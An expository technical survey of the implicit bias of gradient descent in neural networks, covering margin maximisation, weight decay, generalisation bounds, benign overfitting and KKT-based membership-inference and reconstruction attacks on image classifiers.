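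Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1) and (10, −1), both with label +1. The weights of an ordinary linear classifier converge to the direction (1, 1), which puts the decision boundary 1.41 from the nearest example. If u and v start equal and positive, the coefficients (p, uv) converge instead to the direction (2, 9), which has the smallest p for a given margin. The boundary is then 1.19 from the nearest examples. Kunin and colleagues warn that minimising such a lopsided norm can make a network less robust to small changes in its inputs.

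Weights just before batch normalisation have rate zero, because their scale does not affect the output. Their norm stays constant under gradient flow, because the gradient is perpendicular to them. In ResNet-18, which has normalisation and skip connections, the theorem's norm includes only the last layer's weights and bias, so the theorem does not imply any direct pressure on the size of the other weights.

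The proof assumes that the rescaled weights converge and that the network needs a substantial contribution from its highest-rate weights to separate the data. The second assumption is doubtful for the last bias of a wide network, since the hidden units can usually fit the labels without it.

Cai and colleagues treat that case. They call a network near-homogeneous of order M if the error in Euler's identity satisfies

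|w·∇f − M f| ≤ p′(‖w‖)

for some polynomial p of degree at most M with non-negative coefficients, and if the output and its gradient grow no faster than ‖w‖ᴹ and ‖w‖^(M−1). The error may then grow like ‖w‖^(M−1), which is one order slower than the output. In the network with the bias c, M is 2 and the error is exactly |c|, which is at most ‖w‖.

This error sets the loss threshold. For the network above, the total exponential loss must fall below e^(−‖w‖), which is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ if the norm is 10. At that point the highest-order part of the network, here the sum without c, separates the data by itself. The limiting direction is that of a KKT point for this part, in the ordinary L2 norm of all the weights. The last bias becomes negligible, whereas in the theorem of Kunin and colleagues it is the only weight that counts. The two results are compatible because this one applies when the highest-order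 part can separate the data alone, and theirs applies when it cannot.

The near-homogeneous class includes networks with biases, skip connections, max pooling and common smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it covers ResNets without batch normalisation. For networks with kinks, such as ReLU networks, the theorem shows that the margin rises and the direction converges, but the KKT conclusion requires continuous gradients. Normalisation layers and softmax attention fall outside the class because their outputs stay bounded however large the weights are.

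### Softmax attention

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, combine information from different positions in the input. Each position gets a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that are proportional to e^score and add up to one. So far the theory of implicit regularisation covers only very simple attention layers.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a minimal attention model that must find and copy the matching item in a sequence. Under technical conditions, gradient descent with the square loss makes the matrix that computes the attention scores grow without bound, and its direction converges to that of a maximum-margin solution. The softmax supplies the exponential tail that the square loss lacks. If the correct item's score leads by g, the wrong items receive about e^(−g) of the attention, so the squared error falls like e^(−2g).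 The lead should then grow like ½ log t with training time t, which matches the rate the paper proves for the norm.

In a related model, *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) finds that gradient flow concentrates attention on a few positions even when a more even spread could produce the same output. Training makes attention more concentrated in both models, but neither result gives a norm that a full transformer would minimise.

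### Weight decay

With an explicit penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², training under the exponential loss can settle at finite weights, where the penalty balances the gradient:

w = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇qᵢ(w), with αᵢ = e^(−qᵢ)/λ

*ImpMIA* (2025), a paper on detecting which examples a network was trained on, points out that this has the same form as the first KKT condition for the largest margin. But here every αᵢ is positive, so examples that are not support vectors keep some influence, and tied support vectors need not have exactly equal outputs.

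For realistic penalties, the solution's direction differs noticeably from the minimum-norm direction. In the three-input linear example, λ = 0.0005 gives w = (6.4, 5.8), which is 2.8° away. λ would have to be around 10⁻⁸⁸ to bring the angle within 0.1°. A finite penalty therefore gives a compromise between all the examples instead of the maximum-margin solution.

In deep homogeneous networks, the penalty can also prevent learning altogether. Near zero, the output scales as ‖w‖ᴸ and the penalty as ‖w‖². When L is greater than two, zero is therefore a local minimum of the penalised loss, and weights that start too small decay to it.

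When a normalisation layer follows the weights, weight decay mainly makes their direction change faster. Shrinking these weights leaves the network's output unchanged but makes their gradient larger, in inverse proportion to their norm. A step of gradient descent therefore turns them by an angle proportional to η/‖w‖².

AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, separately from the gradient update. Since Adam moves a weight by at most about η per step on average, no weight can stay much larger than 1/λ in absolute value. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 theorem by Xie and Li that, for smooth models, every limit point of AdamW satisfies the KKT conditions for minimising the loss subject to a bound on the largest absolute weight. The maximum-coordinate norm appears here again, but as an explicit limit on the weights rather than a preference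 among networks that already fit the data.

### How close the theorems come to current practice

Among standard architectures, image classifiers come closest to meeting the theorems' assumptions. Cai and colleagues' result applies to a deep ResNet with smooth activations and no normalisation, if full-batch gradient descent brings its loss below the threshold it requires. But practitioners normally keep the normalisation layers and use random batches. Kunin and colleagues' theorem allows normalisation but assumes gradient flow, and the result for random batches assumes a homogeneous network.

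The theory is much further from covering large language models, which combine softmax attention, normalisation and usually AdamW. No theorem here covers that combination. Their training data is also not separable, because it contains identical openings that continue in different ways. No network can predict every next word correctly in such data, so the loss cannot approach zero, and the argument that the weights must grow forever in a maximum-margin direction does not apply.

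## Does a small norm explain good predictions?

Even if training always reached a minimum-norm solution, showing that this solution predicts well would take a separate argument. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* presents the link between implicit bias and good prediction as a common belief, not a theorem. The usual arguments for this link rely on a margin bound or on stability.

### What a margin bound guarantees

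Take a ReLU network with K layers and no biases, and divide each layer's weights by their norm. Let m be the margin of the rescaled network on n training examples whose inputs have length at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the training set,

test error ≤ C√K/(m√n) + C√(log(1/δ)/n)

for some constant C. (This form treats m as fixed in advance. Letting it depend on the data adds a small logarithmic term.) In words, the network rarely errs on new data if its margin is large compared with √(K/n).

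The bound combines two results that Bartlett and colleagues review. The first bounds the test error of any function in a set by the sum of its average training loss, four times the set's Rademacher complexity, and a term of order 1/√n. It requires a loss that is not too steep and is at least one on every misclassified example. The hinge loss meets both conditions. The second result is the earlier complexity bound, √K·Bᴷ/√n for layers of norm at most B. Scaling the network up, with equal layer norms, until its margin is one makes its hinge loss on the training set zero and Bᴷ equal to 1/m. Only the complexity term and the term of order 1/√n then remain.

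Among all the networks that fit the data, the minimum-norm solution has the largest m and therefore the smallest bound. When the labels contain no noise, this is enough to prove that it predicts well given a large training set. If some network with unit-norm layers classifies every possible input correctly with margin at least m*, then the minimum-norm solution for any training set also has a margin of at least m*, so its bound falls like 1/√n. This step requires the global minimum, because a KKT point can have a margin far below m*, and then the bound may be useless.

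The margins researchers have measured are too small for this bound to limit the error rate. In Lyu and Li's MNIST run, the four-layer network's margin ended at 1.18 × 10⁻³. Even with C = 1 and images of length one, that margin makes the first term of the bound about 6.9, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound also did not track the test error, which rose slightly between epoch 38 and the end of the run while the first term fell from about 145 to about 6.9.

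### Stability, and why exact fits lack it

In 2020 Poggio and colleagues gave a different argument, that a minimum norm implies minimum uniform stability, which "suggests minimum expected error". A training method has uniform stability β if replacing one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than β. On average, the test loss then exceeds the training loss by at most β.

An explicit penalty makes a linear classifier stable. Suppose training minimises the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², and the inputs have length at most one. Replacing one of the n examples changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 2/n. Because the penalty makes the objective λ-strongly convex, the learned weights move by at most 2/(λn), and β is at most 2/(λn) as well. With 50,000 examples and λ = 0.001, this bound is 0.04. But the bound grows without limit as λ goes to zero, so it gives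 no guarantee for the minimum-norm solution, which is reached in that limit.

A method that always fits every training label cannot be uniformly stable. If the label of one training example changes from +1 to −1, the method must reverse its prediction on that input, so the error there changes by one, whatever the norm of the weights. The minimum-norm solution may be the least unstable exact fit, but it is still not uniformly stable. Bartlett and colleagues write that stability arguments do not appear to apply to interpolating solutions.

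Banburski and colleagues in Poggio's group make a similar distinction in *Theory III*. They argue that training stopped at a finite time resembles training with a penalty, which is stable, whereas the solution in the limit is "not stable, does not generalize but may perform well". By "generalize" they mean that the training and test errors agree, not that the test error is low.

### Error against width on CIFAR-10

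The group's theory grew out of an observation about wide networks. In *Theory IIIb*, Poggio and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. It had 16 channels in each hidden layer, no pooling and about 10,000 weights. They ran stochastic gradient descent for 70 epochs in batches of 100 images, without data augmentation or explicit regularisation. When they widened the layers, the classification error on test images did not rise, even when the weights greatly outnumbered the training images, though the cross-entropy on test images rose somewhat. Networks with this architecture also reached zero training error on random labels, so they had the capacity to overfit.

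The margin bound may explain the flat error curve. A wide network can copy a narrower one by setting the weights of its extra neurons to zero, which changes neither the norm nor the margin. The largest possible margin therefore cannot fall as the width grows, so the bound for the minimum-norm solution cannot rise. However, this is only an upper bound on the error, and the explanation assumes that training finds the largest margin at every width.

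Poggio and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their paper explains why the test error doesn't get worse as the number of weights grows, but "does NOT explain why such test error is low". They conjectured that margin maximisation is only one of several reasons for the low error. They proposed that many real tasks have a compositional structure, in which each part of the answer depends on a few neighbouring inputs. Deep networks with local connections can approximate functions with this structure using far fewer weights than shallow networks. They also proposed that stochastic gradient descent tends to select broad, flat minima. The large margin would then prevent overfitting in the classification error, provided that few inputs lie close to the boundary between classes.

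By 2020 they had become more ambitious and suggested that the stability argument would explain good prediction itself. In the more cautious *Theory III*, Banburski and colleagues state that their mechanism explains what happens when the training set grows and the architecture stays fixed, but not the common case in which the weights far outnumber the examples.

### Meaningless labels lead to a KKT point too

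The convergence theorem for homogeneous networks applies whether the labels are true or random. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the network trained on true labels classified test images well, but the one trained on random labels did no better than guessing. Being near a KKT point therefore can't explain why one network predicts well and another doesn't.

A natural reply is that the two KKT points have different margins. If networks with unit-norm layers can fit typical random labels with margin m, their Rademacher complexity is at least m, so the complexity bound keeps m below a constant times √(K/n). The margin must clearly exceed this same threshold for the margin bound to be useful.

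The largest normalised margin can be much smaller when some labels are random, as a linear example shows. Take 10,000 inputs of length one. Each has a component of ½ or −½ along a shared direction, matching the sign of its true label, and the rest of the input is perpendicular to the shared direction and to every other input. With the true labels, the largest margin is 0.50, and it stays near this value as examples are added. If half of the labels are wrong at random, the shared direction no longer helps, and the classifier has to memorise each example using its perpendicular component. The largest margin is then 0.0087, and it shrinks like 1/√n as the number of examples n grows.

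This reply is plausible for deep networks, but the theory does not establish it. In the MNIST run, √(K/n) is about 0.008, larger than the measured margin of 0.0012, so the inequality above does not rule out an equally large margin on random labels. A proof would need much sharper constants, or a bound that uses more information about the data.

Poggio and colleagues also looked at random labels in 2020. After training, they divided each layer's weights by their norm and compared the cross-entropy on training and test data. The difference went very slowly to zero as they added randomly labelled images. This supports the claim that the normalised networks have limited complexity, but it is not evidence of good prediction, because nobody can predict a random label. If the normalised outputs are close to zero, both losses are close to log 10, or about 2.3, the loss of a uniform guess among ten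 classes.

### When memorised noise does no harm

Real datasets often contain some wrong labels, and bounds of this kind cannot explain how a network that fits those labels still predicts well. Bartlett and colleagues explain why in the case of regression. The bounds hold for every distribution of inputs, so they must also cover a test set that repeats the training inputs with fresh noise in the labels. An exact fit reproduces the training noise, so its squared error on the fresh labels is twice the noise variance, while the best possible predictor's error equals the noise variance. A bound that covers this case therefore cannot guarantee an excess error below the noise variance, however many training examples there are.

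Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks*, avoid this obstacle by making assumptions about the inputs. They study a two-layer network of leaky ReLUs with slope γ on negative inputs, and train only its first layer. The training inputs must be nearly orthogonal. If they all have the same length, its square must be at least 3n/γ³ times the largest inner product between two different inputs, in absolute value. Every KKT point then assigns the same labels as a linear classifier of the form

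w = Σᵢ sᵢyᵢxᵢ

where all the coefficients sᵢ are positive and of similar size. This holds for any width and any initial weights.

Frei and colleagues consider two classes of inputs, centred at μ and −μ, to show how such a classifier can memorise noise harmlessly. Each input is its class centre plus independent noise of variance one in every coordinate. Suppose there are 100 training examples in a million dimensions, μ has length 100, ten of the labels are wrong, and every sᵢ is one. The ten wrong labels cancel ten correct ones, so adding up the examples gives w = 80μ plus the sum of 100 noise vectors.

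- On a new input, the term 80μ contributes 80 × 100² = 800,000 towards the correct class. The random contributions have a typical size of about 13,000, so w almost never mistakes the class.
- On a wrongly labelled training example, 80μ contributes 800,000 against the given label. But w also contains that example's own noise vector, which contributes its squared length, about 1,000,000, in favour of the label. The total is about 200,000, so w fits the wrong label.

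Each noise vector helps w to fit its own example and has almost no effect on other inputs. Frei and colleagues proved that the same thing happens at every KKT point for two families of distributions. In both, the labels are wrong with probability η, which is at most 0.49γ². The network fits all the training labels, and its error on new data is only slightly above the lowest possible error, η.

These are among the few results that derive good prediction in a nonlinear network from the KKT conditions. They show that every KKT point predicts well, whether or not it has minimum norm. However, the assumption about the data is very strong. In one of their examples, a single coordinate with variance d^ρ determines the true label, the other d − 1 coordinates have variance one, and ρ lies between ½ and 1. With n examples, the dimension d must then be at least about n^(1/(1−ρ)), which is roughly 10⁸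 for ρ = ¾ and n = 100. CIFAR-10 cannot meet the condition, because nearly orthogonal inputs in this sense are linearly independent, and 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each can't be.

A network that predicts well on ordinary inputs may still be vulnerable to small changes in them. Frei and colleagues cite a result by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir that, for ReLU networks on nearly orthogonal data, the implicit bias favours networks that are not adversarially robust, so a small, carefully chosen change to the input can alter the predicted label. In the example above, new inputs have length about 1,005 and typically lie about 62 from the decision boundary of w, so a change of about 6% of their length in the right direction is enough to alter the label. The classifier that uses μ alone would keep them about 100 from its boundary, so memorising the noise reduces the distance by over a third.

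### Bounds that fail although predictions are good

The same example shows a deeper problem with explanations based on the complexity of a set of functions. If we reverse the noise vector of every training example but keep its class centre and label, the resulting dataset is exactly as likely as the original. On the correctly labelled examples in this reversed dataset, w scores 800,000 − 1,000,000 = −200,000, and on the wrongly labelled ones it scores about −1,800,000. The classifier therefore misclassifies every example in the reversed dataset, even though its error on new data is close to the minimum.

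One type of bound guarantees that, on nearly every dataset, every classifier in some set has an error on that dataset close to its true error. Bartlett and colleagues point to a 2019 paper by Nagarajan and Kolter, which describes a classification problem where training predicts well but any bound of this type must fail. The reversed datasets contradict the guarantee whenever the set contains the classifiers that training produces. Choosing a different norm would not help, because the failure affects every such set.

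Nagarajan and Kolter also found that the norms in trained networks can grow with the number of training examples. In the margin bound, quadrupling the number of examples halves the factor 1/√n. If this also more than doubles the product of the layers' norms at a fixed margin, the bound gets worse even though the test error improves. In their experiments, several published bounds increased with the size of the training set.

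### Stopping before the limit

If the labels are noisy and the inputs are not nearly orthogonal, the minimum-norm direction can give worse predictions than directions reached earlier in training. Wu and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, where the true weights involved only the first 100 coordinates. Test loss and test error were both low if gradient descent stopped at a suitable time, but they rose once the classifier began to fit all the training labels.

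A small norm helps explain why the early-stopped classifier predicts well. Let v be the true weights, and let gradient flow start from zero. For a convex loss, the flow never moves away from a point with a lower training loss, as in the earlier comparison with the regularisation path. So until its training loss has fallen to that of v, the flow stays within ‖v‖ of v, and its norm is at most 2‖v‖. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for finite steps and combine it with Rademacher bounds to show that the stopped classifier predicts well. Early stopping controls complexity here by keeping the norm of the weights small, not through the direction they would eventually take.

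Their lower bound for classifiers that fit all the labels assumes that the inputs vary in about n log n dimensions and that only a few coordinates affect the label. With high probability, the error rate of any such classifier then exceeds the best possible error rate by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion.

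This is consistent with the harmless memorisation that Frei and colleagues found, because their conditions require far more dimensions, at least about n² when the noise is equally strong in all directions. Memorising one wrong label then has little effect on predictions for other inputs. With only n log n dimensions, the memorised labels interfere with new predictions.

How much this matters for image networks depends on how noisy their labels are. In Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, validation error fell slightly or stayed level after the network had fitted the training set, so stopping early would not have lowered it.

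### Good fits without gradient descent

Another challenge is that networks can predict well without being trained by gradient descent. In *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues argued that good prediction does not require gradient descent's implicit bias. They fitted small training sets by other means, such as drawing weights at random until a network fitted the data, and the networks still predicted well. *Deep lifts* (2026) argues the same, claiming in its subtitle that neural networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

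A short calculation shows how random guessing could work. Suppose a fraction p of all weight settings classifies every possible input correctly. A bad setting, one whose true error rate is above 5%, fits 1,000 independent examples with probability at most 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. On average, then, bad settings that fit the data make up at most about 5 × 10⁻²³ of all settings. If p is one in a million, a random setting that fits is almost certainly a good one. Even if p were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, with more than about 45,000 examples the good settings would outnumber the bad ones that fit.

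This argument depends on whether the architecture gives good functions a large enough share of the possible weights, not on the norm or the margin. Guessing becomes impractical long before the argument fails, because finding a perfect setting would take about 1/p attempts, so such experiments use small problems.

These results show that good prediction does not require gradient descent, but when gradient descent is used, its bias toward particular solutions may still affect the predictions. In several of the linear examples above, different methods find exact fits that give opposite labels to the same new input.

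### Are trained networks near KKT points?

Attempts to extract training data from a network's weights are a separate test of the theory. At a KKT point, the weights are a combination of the support vectors' gradients, w = Σᵢ αᵢ∇qᵢ(w). In a two-layer ReLU network, the incoming weights of each hidden unit are therefore a weighted sum of the support vectors that activate it, so they contain information about the training inputs.

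According to *ImpMIA*, Haim and colleagues used this condition in 2022 to recover training images from networks trained with binary cross-entropy. Their method searches for inputs and coefficients that make the equation hold for the known weights. It recovered dozens of images nearly identical to the originals. Later work extended it to several classes and to networks that build on pretrained features. So far these reconstructions have worked only for training sets of at most a few thousand examples and mostly for simple, fully connected networks.

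*ImpMIA* tests the condition on larger networks with an easier task, which is to identify the training images in a pool of candidates, given the network's weights. The attack computes each candidate's gradient and looks for the coefficients that best reproduce the weights from these gradients. A large coefficient suggests that the image was in the training set. Training images far from the decision boundary should have coefficients near zero, so the method will probably miss many of them.

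The main target was a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 of the 80,000 images in the candidate pool. The table compares the attack with LiRA, a leading method that trains many reference networks and compares their losses with the target's. The attacker did not know how the target had been trained, what share of the pool was training data, or which candidates came from a different source.

| Dataset | Training images identified without a false alarm, *ImpMIA* | The same, LiRA |
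|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.41% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.26% | 2.36% |
| CINIC-10 | 2.47% | 0.66% |

On CIFAR-10, 1.41% is about 350 images. The attack also beat LiRA on VGG16 (0.56% against 0.18%) and ResNet-50 (0.78% against 0.26%). When the attacker knew the training settings, the data source and the share of members, LiRA did better, identifying 5.03% of the CINIC-10 training images compared with 2.28% for the other attack.

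The coefficients evidently contain information about the training set even in networks that don't meet the theorem's assumptions, but the information is limited. In the CIFAR-10 test, a random training image scored higher than a random non-training image 81% of the time, and ranking the images by the size of their loss gradient did equally well. The KKT condition helped mainly with the few images that the attack could identify most confidently.

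These attacks also don't test whether the margin is as large as possible. *ImpMIA* attacks networks trained with weight decay, which can lead to an equation of the same form whatever the margin. A network fitted to random labels would also satisfy this equation, so a successful attack is not evidence that the network predicts well.
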